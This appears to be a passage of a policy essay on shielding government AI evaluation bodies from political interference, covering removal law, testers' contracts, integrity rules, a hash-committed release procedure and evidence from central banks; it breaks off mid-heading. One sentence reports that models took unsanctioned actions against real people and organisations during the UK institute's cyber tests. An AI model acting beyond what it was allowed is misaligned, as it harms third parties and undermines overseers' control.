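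In the closest case so far, the court ruled for the president. In May 2025 the White House fired Alvin Brown, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, in a short email that gave no reason. His lawyers at Democracy Forward say the board investigates accidents, writes reports and makes safety recommendations, which is close to what AI evaluators do. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, a federal district judge dismissed his case on 31 October 2026, holding that under *Slaughter* the board's members exercise executive power.

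An evaluator's lawyers could argue that the safety board is different because it can subpoena evidence and rules on pilots' appeals when they lose their licences. A district court's ruling also doesn't bind other courts. Still, the safety board was the best existing example of a protected body that mainly investigates and reports, and it lost at the first attempt. Congress would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on courts to uphold the same protection for an evaluator.

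That reading also means that a legal right to demand unreleased models would make the evaluator look more executive and so weaken its head's claim to job protection. Congress could give the power to demand models to a separate agency, but the president would then control which models the testers received. Congress can subpoena evidence itself, so a body working for it might get access that way, though nobody has tried this with an AI model.

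### The director's rank

As a less ambitious plan, Congress could pass a law today that allows the director of the US center to be fired only for cause. Because of the director's low rank, some precedent would support such a law. The Commerce Department, not the president, appoints the director, who is therefore probably either an ordinary employee or an "inferior officer", meaning an official who works under someone the president appointed. Since 1886, the Supreme Court has let Congress limit the dismissal of some inferior officers appointed by department heads.

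That precedent may not last. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the decision did not explicitly address inferior officers, but raises the question of whether a president could remove them directly. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks the decision makes similar arguments about civil servants possible. Sotomayor noted that the government's lawyer had not denied that his reasoning also applied to inferior officers.

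### What Congress can still require

Congress can still make dismissals slower and more visible by requiring the president to notify Congress and give reasons. The law already requires 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation for firing inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without either. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and fire them again a month later. A notice rule gives Congress and the press time to object, as the outside review did for Allen Astin, but it can't stop the president from firing an official.

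Congress can also set qualifications for the director. Requiring several years of technical research experience would exclude a purely political appointee, though a president could still look for a qualified person willing to do what the president wanted.

Requiring Senate consent for the director of the US center would give senators a say in who replaces a dismissed director. It would also bring the post under the Vacancies Act, which generally limits acting heads to 210 days. No such limit applies now, so the director of NIST can run the center as its acting head for as long as the department likes.

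The Congressional Research Service also lists rules that stop a board from acting without a minimum number of members, or without a vote from the minority party. These rules make sense for a regulator, because a president who fired members would also lose the ability to use the agency. They could backfire for an evaluation body, because a president who wanted no reports could fire enough members to leave the board unable to publish. It would be safer to require a full board for withholding a report rather than for releasing one.

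Placing a body outside the executive branch can offer more protection, but where that branch ends is disputed. In May 2025 the White House fired Shira Perlmutter, head of the US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. A day earlier, the office had released a report that questioned some uses of copyrighted work to train AI. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the dismissal, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the dismissal was legal. But the Court let Perlmutter stay in office during her lawsuit, which it did not do for Slaughter.

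### The testers' contracts

Rank-and-file testers matter as much as the director because they know when somebody has changed a result. Their job protection depends on how the government hired them.

| Type of post in the US government | Protection against dismissal | How a superior could end it more quietly |
|---|---|---|
| Career post after probation | Written notice, a chance to reply and an appeal | Move the person to other work or reclassify the post |
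| Career post during probation | An appeal on a few narrow grounds | Decline to confirm the person at the end |
| Term post, usually up to four years | Much the same as a career post after the first year or two | Let the term expire |
| Academic on loan from a university | Little, but the university job remains | End the loan |

The US center does not appear to publish how many of its staff hold each kind of post. Many must be fairly new, since the center is less than three years old, and NIST's personnel system can keep research scientists on probation for up to three years. NIST dismissed dozens of probationary employees in March 2025. In April, Trump ordered agencies to let new employees go at the end of probation unless a manager certified that keeping them served the public interest. A tester on probation who reports an awkward finding therefore needs a manager's approval to stay.

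Agencies have used "direct hire" authority to recruit AI specialists. It skips some steps in selection but doesn't by itself reduce job protection afterwards, whereas temporary terms do. Suppose a body has 40 testers on two-year contracts with staggered end dates. About 20 contracts expire each year, so an unfriendly minister could replace half the team annually without dismissing anyone. The special hiring provisions in H.R. 9363 would help with pay but might leave the center's most senior scientists with the least job security.

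Academics on loan from a university can refuse an order at less risk to their careers, because tenure gives them a job to return to. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor, has worked as a research director at the UK institute. But a government can also pressure the university. In 2025 the Trump administration froze research grants to several American universities while demanding changes in how they were run.

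### Career posts that influence policy

A president can also remove protection from a whole class of career posts. On his first day back in office, Trump revived a first-term plan to reclassify career officials whose work influences policy, in a category now called Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, issued the final rule in February 2026. It had estimated that the rule would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. Officials in these posts keep their career status but lose the right to appeal against dismissal, along with the usual notice and chance to reply. A post moves into the category only when the president orders it.

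The administration argues that officials who shape policy should answer to the elected president, and that the old procedures made it too hard to dismiss people who performed poorly or resisted instructions. The rule formally bars dismissals based on personal politics, but without an outside appeal, an official would struggle to show that the stated reason for a dismissal was a pretext.

Whether AI testers fall into this category depends on what their jobs include. Running hacking exercises and recording the scores is not policymaking, but drafting guidelines or advising on which score should trigger action arguably is. The center's small staff probably do both. Splitting the two kinds of work into separate jobs would give the testers a stronger case for staying out of the category, but it would also make it harder for them to explain their findings to policymakers, which the center already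 struggles to do.

### Who hears the appeal?

Career testers who keep their appeal rights can challenge a dismissal before the three-member Merit Systems Protection Board, but the president can dismiss the board's members too. Trump fired one of them, Cathy Harris, in February 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld her dismissal that December. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case the day after it decided *Slaughter*, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

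The board can also fail when it has too few members to issue final decisions, as happened for several months in 2025. An earlier gap lasted from 2017 to 2022 and left about 3,800 cases waiting. The board's administrative judges can still make first rulings during such a gap, but a tester who wins may wait years for the case to end.

### Whistleblower law

Federal law protects employees who reveal lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public health or safety. In 2012 Congress extended this protection to employees who expose censorship of research or technical information, if the censorship causes one of those harms. The law might protect a tester who revealed that an official had deleted evidence of a serious danger, but probably not one who objected to a decision to test mainly Chinese models, because that is a policy choice.

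Whistleblower protection is narrower when the information is secret. Employees may take classified findings to an inspector general or certain other officials, but not to a newspaper. Much of what AI testers know also comes from companies, and a criminal law forbids officials to reveal trade secrets without authorization. Few testers could be sure in advance whether a disclosure would be lawful.

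Employees who challenge their firing can wait years to win. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency planned to cut protection on overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The agency fired him in 2006, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015.

The Special Counsel, who investigates reprisals against whistleblowers, has also lost independence. Trump fired Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger in 2025, and appeals judges let the dismissal go forward, according to WBHM's *Appeals court rules Trump can fire board members of independent agencies*. The new rule leaves agencies to protect their own Schedule Policy/Career staff from reprisals, though the agency may be the one that punished them.

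### British testers

A 2010 law sets out the British civil service's core values, including honesty and impartiality, and requires a code of conduct. Under the code, officials must not "ignore inconvenient facts" when they give advice. A tester at the UK institute who was ordered to falsify a result could refuse and complain to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers. But the code also forbids releasing official information without permission, so the tester couldn't simply publish the true result.

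Dismissed staff can usually go to an employment tribunal only if they have been in the job for two years. That period will fall to six months in January 2027, which will help a young institute with many recent recruits. Tribunals usually award money and rarely give people their jobs back. Whistleblowers are protected from their first day, unless the disclosure was itself a crime, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act.

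Senior officials have less security. Kwasi Kwarteng removed the Treasury's top official, Tom Scholar, within days of becoming chancellor in September 2022. He needed no American-style change in the law, and Scholar received a payoff. The institute's directors could lose their posts in the same way. Britain does have one advantage over the United States, because if Parliament gave the directors fixed terms and for-cause protection, no court could strike the law down for taking power from the prime minister.

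### Better-paid jobs elsewhere

AI testers can leave more easily than most officials because AI companies would pay them far more. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but much less than the leading companies pay. A tester who is dismissed would lose little money, so the threat of dismissal is weaker than it would be for, say, a hurricane forecaster, who has few employers to choose from outside government.

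Testers can threaten to resign, as Astin's staff did, but a minister who dislikes the findings may be glad to see them go. The people most likely to quit over an altered report are those who care most about accuracy, so the remaining team is more willing to accept the next change. Ordinary turnover also does damage, because it leaves fewer people who remember how the testers set an earlier threshold or why they dropped a test. If a body loses a quarter of its staff each year, only about 42% of the present team will remain after three years (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

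The same job market gives companies influence, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to embarrass it now. American law restricts how former officials may lobby their old agency for a new employer, but generally lets them take the job. A longer ban on taking such jobs would reduce this conflict, but it would also deter recruits, who would be giving up their best-paid options. Higher pay would help with both problems, though no government is likely to match what the companies pay.

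Testers who resign still owe confidentiality to the government, and often to the company whose model they tested, so they may not be free to explain what they found, even if they can say that they left.

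## Can a right to publish hold when findings may be dangerous?

A tester with a secure job still can't publish a finding unless the rules allow it, and no sensible rule would let testers publish everything. A full report on a cyber evaluation might include working attack code, a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or details of how a company trained its model. But officials who simply dislike a finding can also cite security to withhold it, and outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the report.

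Evaluation bodies can still publish a good deal about dangerous subjects. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. MLex (2026) carried the institute's statement with a technical report attached. The incident was awkward for both the institute and the companies, and the institute changed its testing procedures as a result.

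### When is secrecy legitimate?

Officials should have to justify withholding each part of a report separately, because the parts carry different risks. Attack code can help a criminal directly, while a success rate is much less useful, and knowing that a test took place rarely helps anyone carry out an attack.

American classification rules already contain part of a test. Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, officials who classify information must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do, and they may not classify it to prevent embarrassment. For AI findings, an official who wants to withhold something should also have to answer these questions:

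- Who could use this passage to cause harm, and how?
- Can they already get the same information elsewhere?
- Would cutting a sentence or a number be enough?
- When will the reason for secrecy end?
- Would you withhold the same details if the result were reassuring?

Withholding details of an unfixed software flaw passes this test until the fix is out. A halt on all public reports, like the one reported in June 2026, fails it because nobody has to name the harm that publishing any particular report would cause.

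The test is hardest to apply to an open-weight model that gives real help with making a pathogen. Naming the model would tell attackers what to download, and the developer couldn't recall existing copies. The body might have to report the finding to a legislative committee in secret and publish only how many findings it withheld, such as one out of nine that quarter.

### NIST's integrity rules

NIST's scientific integrity policy applies to the US center's staff and has two quite different versions. NIST's *Scientific Integrity* (2019) bars non-scientific interference in reporting research, except where the law forbids release or where privacy, proprietary information or national security needs protecting. It treats suppressing or concealing valid research as a violation, but only when NIST's own managers or scientists do it. Like NOAA's policy in the hurricane case, it doesn't cover officials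 outside the agency who order the suppression.

The later version, NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), was much stronger. It applied to political appointees at NIST and expressly banned censorship and unreasonable delay during clearance. Press officers and other officials could not ask scientists for changes that made the presentation of a finding less accurate. Complaints about the director's office had to go to the Commerce Department or another outside organisation. An integrity officer published a yearly report, and NIST's leaders could not change its substance.

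NIST seems to have returned to its weaker, pre-2021 policy, according to *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026), a comparison of archived agency websites for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. That policy is vague about who enforces it and doesn't explain what happens after a complaint. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* page, last updated in August 2025, still gives an integrity officer's name and email address. NIST was revising its programme that year to fit a new executive order, according to SPARC's *GSS Policy Brief* (2025).

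### The "gold standard science" order

President Trump signed that order on 23 May 2025. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* says that government science should be reproducible, open about uncertainty, free of conflicts of interest and subject to unbiased peer review. It accuses the Biden administration of politicising science, citing public health guidance on reopening schools that included edits from a teachers' union. The complaint is fair if outside groups did reshape that guidance for their own benefit. Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the order in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*.

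Parts of the order favour publication. Agencies must release, in a timely manner, the data and conclusions behind scientific information that will clearly affect important public policies or business decisions. A test result that led to export controls on a model would seem to qualify.

But the order has exceptions that could cover most of the US center's work. Agencies must still follow their policies on national security and confidential business information. The head of an agency alone decides whether the order applies to anything that concerns a national security function. The center's mission is largely to test for national security risks, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could probably exempt most of what it does. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

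Critics object most to the order's enforcement. The order restored the integrity policies of January 2021 until agencies wrote new ones, and it put a political appointee in charge of judging violations. The appointee may consult scientists but doesn't have to. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, complains in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the order does nothing to prevent political interference before a finding comes out, yet lets an appointee decide when a finding needs "correcting". The order also calls for agencies to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific views. A tester could cite that protection, but the appointee would decide whether it applied.

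### Complaining at the Commerce Department

The U.S. Department of Commerce issued its own rules under the order in August 2026. *Scientific Integrity* (2026) covers everyone at the department who handles scientific information, including political appointees. It would have applied to the Commerce officials who insisted on criticising the forecasters in the hurricane case, but not to the White House chief of staff who started the affair.

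NIST handles complaints about its own staff if it has a procedure for them. Otherwise, a complaint goes to the department's integrity officer, whom the Secretary chooses and who reports to the Deputy Secretary. The officer has 14 days to decide whether to investigate, and then picks a committee of five department employees. The committee has 120 days to investigate and 30 more to write its report, and the officer then has seven days to rule. The process can take 171 days. If the complaint is about someone who works directly under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, the officer must send it to the inspector general.

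The penalties range from a written warning to dismissal, but the officer refers employees who broke the rules to their own supervisors for discipline. A supervisor who wanted the finding changed may not want to punish the person who changed it. Complainants also lose the promise of confidentiality once the officer rules.

The definition of falsification includes leaving out results so that the record misrepresents the research, which would cover deleting an alarming test run. But none of the definitions mentions delaying or withholding an accurate report, so a tester would have to argue that doing so breaches the department's general commitment to honesty, objectivity and transparency.

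### The proposed Scientific Integrity Act

A bill in Congress would close that gap. The U.S. Senate's *Scientific Integrity Act* (2026), which Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced in May, would require every federal agency that does research to ban suppressing findings or "delaying without scientific merit". Agencies could review a paper before release, but only for technical accuracy. A career employee would serve as integrity officer. If anyone, including someone in the White House, overruled that officer outside the official procedure, the agency head would have to report it to Congress within 30 days.

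The bill handles dangerous findings less well. Its ban on delay has no exception for security, so on a literal reading it could forbid a short wait while a company fixes a flaw. But its right to publish is subject to existing law, including the laws on classified information and trade secrets. Officials could therefore still keep a finding secret by classifying it, and the bill gives testers no new way to challenge that. It also sets no deadline for the accuracy review. The White House science office, whose head reportedly helps manage the US center, would approve each agency's policy.

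The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Advancing the Scientific Integrity Act* (2026) calls the bill's protections the strongest in modern history. Barbati-Dajches says the bill has bipartisan support, but AIP's *Scientific Integrity Act of 2026* (2026) lists 20 Democratic cosponsors in the Senate and no Republicans.

### How statistical agencies release figures

Statistical agencies protect findings differently, by setting the release date before anybody knows the result. According to the White House budget office (OMB 2008), the Nixon administration issued the American rule after critics accused it of misrepresenting unemployment figures in 1971.

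Under the 1985 version, OMB's *Compilation, Release, and Evaluation of Principal Federal Economic Indicators*, agencies publish a calendar of release dates for the coming year. They should release most figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they cover. Agencies must give at least three reports' notice before changing the method behind a monthly figure, so officials can't quietly adopt a more flattering method after a bad month.

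The rule also limits who sees the figures early and what they may say. The president gets them in advance through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Other executive branch officials, except the agency's technical staff, had to wait an hour after release before commenting, until OMB (2024) cut the wait to 30 minutes. The delay gives the public a chance to read the figures before a politician interprets them. Because of the delay, Air Force One sometimes took off late so that Barack Obama could comment on good jobs numbers, according to Axios' *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022).

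Presidents can also break the rule. In January 2026, Trump posted a chart that included the December jobs figures the evening before their release. The White House called this inadvertent and said it was reviewing its procedures. Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, says in CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday* that early disclosure can lead to fines or even jail but has usually been punished lightly. The leak didn't change the figures, though, and the full report came out on schedule.

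Britain has similar rules. Under the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Short guide to Code of Practice Standard three*, departments should keep a 12-month release calendar, give an exact date four weeks ahead where possible and normally publish at 9:30 am. They must keep ministers' statements out of the statistical release.

British ministers have kept more control over early access to official statistics. The UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-release access* explains that Cabinet Office ministers, not the authority, set the rules. The usual limit is 24 hours. Michael Scholar, then the authority's chairman, complained that this left "too many dark hours" in which nobody could see what was happening. The authority proposed three hours instead, according to Research Live's *Stats Authority calls for cut to ministers’ early access to official figures*. In 2017 the national statistician went further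 and ended ministers' early access to his own office's figures because it damaged public trust (Public Finance's *ONS scraps pre-release access for ministers* (2017) reports his letter).

Other departments still allow some people to see figures before publication. Under its release policy, DSIT, the UK institute's former department, must publish the job titles of everyone who saw a figure early. The policy also forbids those people to use their access to change the figure's content or the timing of its release. An evaluation body could copy both rules.

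The calendar needs to change more, because AI companies don't release models monthly. An evaluation body could instead count its deadline from the start of each test. Security agencies would also need more than 24 hours with a report that might contain attack methods.

### What developers may review

A testing agreement can restrict publication before a test begins. NIST's 2019 policy allows limits set by contracts that the agency freely signed before doing the research, so a clause giving a developer a veto would not violate the policy. The US center's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI include directives from the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan, CIO Dive reports. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The public accounts don't show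 whether a developer may see a report before release, ask for changes or block publication.

Developers have good reasons to see a draft. They may notice that the testers used the wrong settings or find a trade secret in a footnote, and they need time to fix any weakness the report describes. An agreement could meet these needs without giving the developer a veto over publication. It could allow the developer two weeks to comment, require the evaluation body to correct errors and remove real trade secrets, and let the developer publish a reply alongside the report.

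Security researchers already work to deadlines like this. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details. Since July 2025 it has also announced each report within about a week of making it, naming the product and the deadline but not describing the flaw. Unlike most evaluation bodies, Project Zero can test software that is already on sale, so an unhappy maker can't respond by withdrawing access.

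### A release procedure in 60 days

These rules can be combined into one procedure. Suppose the body runs 100 attempts with the earlier invented model, which breaks into a simulated company network 10% of the time.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The body registers the test in public |
| 1–20 | Testers run the test |
| 21 | They freeze the report and publish its hash |
| 24 | The developer and a security agency receive a public summary and a classified annex |
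| 38 | The time for objections ends |
| 40 | Unresolved objections go to an outside reviewer |
| 50 | The reviewer's time to decide ends |
| 60 | The body publishes the summary |

**Registering the test.** The public entry lists the model, the risk, the number of attempts, the main measure and the date a summary is due. If the model is still a commercial secret, the entry can use a code name. Once the entry is public, outsiders know that a result should exist and when to expect it.

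On day 21 the testers sign off the report and stop editing it. They can still correct errors later, but they must record each correction separately, with a date and a reason.

The report has a summary and an annex. The testers write the summary themselves. It gives the 10 successes in 100 attempts, the uncertainty and the test conditions, and lists the kinds of detail they left out. The annex contains the attack steps and any unfixed flaws.

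**Hearing objections.** Each objection must be in writing, identify a passage and answer the questions about harm. For example, if the security agency points out that the summary names a router with an unfixed flaw, the testers remove the name. If the agency also wants "one in ten" changed to "rarely", the testers refuse, because an attacker can't learn a method from the number. If the developer says that the testers used an outdated version of the model, the testers check and, if necessary, rerun the test and set a new public deadline.

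Ministers don't need to take part in this stage, since security agencies are better judges of whether a passage is dangerous. Ministers can see the summary on day 59, a day before the public. If the finding calls for urgent action, the body should brief them at once and record the date.

A reviewer who settles disputes over publication needs a security clearance and a job that doesn't depend on the minister. In Britain, a serving or retired judge could do this, as judges already approve many of the intelligence agencies' warrants. This is harder to arrange in the United States. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a reviewer who could order publication would probably be exercising executive power, so the president could dismiss them. A reviewer who worked for Congress would be safer from dismissal, but could probably only advise.

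The summary is published by default on day 60, as written, if nobody has objected by day 38 or the reviewer hasn't upheld an objection by day 50. This prevents anyone from holding up a report simply by not replying. An overworked agency might miss a harmful detail, so the default should apply only to the summary, never to the annex. The agency could also have one 14-day extension if a named official requests it and the body publishes the request.

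### Proving that nobody changed the report

A cryptographic hash lets outsiders check later whether the report has changed since day 21, without seeing it that day. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is always 64 characters long with SHA-256, a common hash function. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody should be able to work out the file from the string or find a second file that produces the same string.

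A plain hash is not safe enough when outsiders can guess the contents. If they knew the wording of a one-line result and only the percentage was missing, they could hash all 101 versions from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The testers therefore put a long random number, r, in front of the report before they hash it:

published value = H(r ‖ report)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The testers keep r secret until they release the report. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and compare the result with the value from day 21.

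The body won't release the annex with the summary, so it needs to hash the sections separately. Each section gets its own random number and its own hash, and the body publishes a hash of the whole list:

c₁ = H(r₁ ‖ section 1), c₂ = H(r₂ ‖ section 2), and so on

published value = H(c₁ ‖ c₂ ‖ … ‖ cₙ)

Suppose the report has 12 sections and two are secret. On day 60 the body releases ten sections with their random numbers, and only the hashes of the other two. An outsider computes the ten hashes, combines them with the other two in a list, and hashes the list. If the result matches the value from day 21, nobody has changed the ten public sections, and the body can't later swap the secret ones without being caught. When the secret sections become safe to release, outsiders can check those too.

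The same method works for a secret danger threshold. A body can publish the threshold's hash before the test and reveal the threshold a year later, which would expose any change officials made after seeing the result.

A hash proves that a report is unchanged, but not that it is true. Officials could prepare two reports with opposite conclusions, publish a hash of each and later reveal the report they preferred. To prevent this, the register should accept only one hash per test. The evaluation body should send copies of that hash to foreign institutes and journalists so that nobody can replace it with a later one.

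### Where a government could break it

| Step | How a government could get around it | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Never start the test, or register an easy one | No entry for a major model, or a weak plan |
| Freezing | Put pressure on the testers before day 21 | Probably nothing |
| Summary and annex | Move almost everything into the annex | A very thin summary |
| Objections | Send dozens on the last day | The number of objections, if the body publishes it |
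| Written reasons | Write "national security" and no more | A reason that explains nothing |
| Outside review | Dismiss the reviewer or leave the post empty | A vacancy |
| Default publication | Order the staff not to publish | A missed deadline |

Testing is most exposed to pressure in the days before the freeze, because that pressure may leave no public trace. The testers could reduce this risk by having their software hash each attempt's log as soon as the attempt finishes. A superior who dropped three alarming runs would then have to explain why the register showed 100 logs and the report only 97. A superior could still influence how the testers interpret the logs.

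A government could also cancel the whole procedure. If the procedure existed only as agency policy, a single order could end it, just as the 2025 order replaced four years of integrity rules. Repealing a statute would require a vote, but the president could still classify the summary on day 59, and staff who published it anyway would risk prosecution. Congress could try to bar the president from classifying it without the reviewer's agreement. The president would probably challenge such a law, because the Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the president's authority over classified information comes mainly from the Constitution. The British Parliament could impose the same rule on ministers without that obstacle.

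## Do formal protections work in practice, and how could an outsider tell?

No study measures whether a statute, a fixed term or a right to publish protects an AI evaluation body, because few such bodies exist and most lack these protections. Researchers have asked the same question about central banks, regulators, budget forecasters and government scientists, and their results mostly favour formal protection, though less strongly than its supporters might hope.

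### Central banks in rich countries

A government that controls its central bank can order low interest rates before an election or have the bank lend it newly created money. Both tend to raise prices later, so economists can check whether independence works by comparing inflation across countries.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates, which suggests that independence lowered inflation without obvious economic harm. The inflation figures run from 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook chart based on the study.

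Sixteen countries is a small sample, and something else could explain the pattern. German voters, for example, might have punished a government for high inflation whatever the law on the central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* argues more generally that such studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation. It also questions whether researchers can reliably turn the wording of a law into a number.

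### Law and practice in 72 countries

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, studied 21 industrial and 51 developing countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored each central bank's law from 0 to 1 on 16 criteria, such as the length of the governor's term and how much the bank could lend to the government. To measure independence in practice, they counted how often the governor changed. They also sent a questionnaire to specialists and got usable answers for 23 countries.

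Central banks' scores for legal independence were almost unrelated to how often their governors changed. Argentina's law scored 0.40 for the 1980s, above the median, and gave the governor a four-year term. But governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, so they lasted about 13 months on average. Japan's law scored only 0.18, yet Japan had some of the lowest inflation in the sample, partly because its finance ministry strongly opposed inflation.

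In the industrial countries, stronger legal protection went with lower inflation. In the developing countries it made no measurable difference, but higher turnover of central bank governors went with higher inflation. The study's estimate implies that inflation in a developing country would rise from 10% to about 19% if the country began replacing its governor every two years instead of every four.

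Cukierman and colleagues suggest that industrial countries may follow their laws more closely. A statute might therefore give an AI evaluation body in Britain or the United States some protection. However, the whole legal effect in industrial countries came from rules that limited lending to the government. Rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal had no significant additional effect.

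That is awkward for anyone who cites this research to support job protection for evaluators. A lending limit forbids a particular act, and outsiders can see when a government breaks it. The closest equivalent for an evaluation body is probably a duty to publish a summary by a fixed date, because outsiders can also see when that duty is broken. The study doesn't show that dismissal rules are useless, since a rule can help even if its effect isn't clear in inflation figures from a few dozen countries.

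On the same scale, the director of the US center would score 0 on length of term, appointment and dismissal, because the Commerce Secretary controls all three. H.R. 9363, the bill that has advanced furthest in Congress, would not change these scores.

### Does turnover cause the damage?

High inflation can also lead to a governor's removal, so turnover might result from inflation rather than cause it. Cukierman and colleagues tested this by using each decade's figures to predict the next decade's. Turnover and inflation each predicted the other, which they called a vicious circle.

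Later researchers were more sceptical. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) followed central bank governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. A governor was more likely to leave office when inflation was high, when the country was politically unstable or when it held an election. The paper concludes that turnover is a poor indicator of independence. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) found that turnover was often no longer associated with inflation once the analysis included other possible causes. Where the association remained, it depended on a group of countries with very high inflation.

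The evidence that legal protections work has become somewhat stronger. *Dynamic Central Bank Independence Indices and Inflation Rate* (Masciandaro and Romelli, 2022) tracks changes in central bank law in 65 countries from 1972 to 2014 and allows for the possibility that inflation itself leads governments to change the law. Its preliminary results suggest that legal independence lowers inflation in both developing and rich countries.

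Who takes over may matter more than how often the leader is replaced. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) found that people's long-term inflation expectations rose only after a government appointed an unorthodox central bank governor for political reasons. By that standard, replacing Collin Burns with Chris Fall, an experienced science official, was a weaker sign of political pressure than the speed of the change suggests.

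Legal protection doesn't stop politicians from putting pressure on central banks. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) used analysts' reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards to count cases of political pressure. About a tenth of the banks faced it in an average year, including some with strong legal protection, and politicians nearly always wanted looser policy. The true figure is probably higher, because analysts can't report pressure they don't hear about, such as a private phone call.

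Formal protections can also shift political pressure to areas they don't cover. In countries where central bank reform brought inflation down, government spending tended to rise, perhaps because politicians had found another way to please voters. If a law guaranteed that an AI evaluation body could publish its findings, its minister might instead try to influence which models it tested.

A central bank is also easier to defend than an AI evaluation body. It sets interest rates, so investors watch it closely and may sell the country's bonds if a president attacks it. An evaluation body sets no policy, which gives politicians less reason to seize it but also leaves it with fewer powerful defenders. AI testing also has no regular figure, like the inflation rate, that would show whether the body was doing its job.

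### Regulators, broadcasters and budget forecasters

In *The formal independence of regulators* (2005), Fabrizio Gilardi scored how much independence the law gave regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. Martino Maggetti compared 16 regulators in Western Europe in *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence from politicians in practice. An agency's age and its ties to regulators in other countries seemed to matter more. However, *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, found that agencies with more formal independence did tend to have more in practice.

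These regulators could set prices or fine companies. Public broadcasters are closer to evaluation bodies, because they can embarrass a minister but can't order anyone to do anything. Hanretty studied 36 of them in *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (2010), using the turnover measure from the research on central banks. Broadcasters with stronger legal protection were more independent, and so were those in larger markets for news, where he expected journalists to have stronger professional standards. AI testers also have a large job market outside government, but mostly at the companies they test.

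Independent fiscal councils, such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, are the closest match to AI evaluation bodies. They publish forecasts or check the government's own, but they can't set taxes. Governments tend to be too optimistic when they make their own forecasts. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries and found that, on average, budget balances were worse than forecast by 0.2% of GDP after one year and 1.5% after three.

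Independent forecasts seem to reduce this bias. In *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (2013), Frankel and Jesse Schreger found less of it in European countries where an independent institution made its own budget forecasts. *Independent fiscal councils* (2019), by Roel Beetsma and colleagues, also linked councils in the EU to more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. Governments that set up councils may already have been more careful than their neighbours, so the councils may not account for all of the difference.

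This is encouraging for AI evaluation bodies, because the councils improved forecasts by producing information, without any power over the budget. But anyone can check a budget forecast against the actual figures within a year or two, and it is harder to check a finding that an AI model is unlikely to attack anyone. If no attack follows, the finding may have been correct, the company's filters may have worked, or nobody may have tried to make the model attack.

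### Asking the scientists

Surveys can reveal pressure that was never written down. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists sent a questionnaire to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 US federal agencies. Only about 4,200 of them, roughly 7%, answered. Half of these respondents agreed that political considerations had hindered their agency's ability to make science-based decisions.

With so few replies, the true share could be almost anything. Among all 63,000 scientists, it would be about 3.5% (half of 7%) if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, and 96.5% if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone isn't enough to narrow the range. The same group's earlier survey, of climate scientists in 2006, had a 19% response rate. The Canadian scientists' union had a higher rate, 26%, but its results have the same weakness.

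An evaluation body is small enough for a much better survey. Suppose 36 of its 40 testers reply and nine report pressure to change a finding. Whatever the other four would have said, the true share is between 22.5% (9 of 40) and 32.5% (13 of 40). But a director could probably guess who had complained in such a small team, so an outside organisation would need to run the survey and publish only totals.

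### How often has the US center changed its head?

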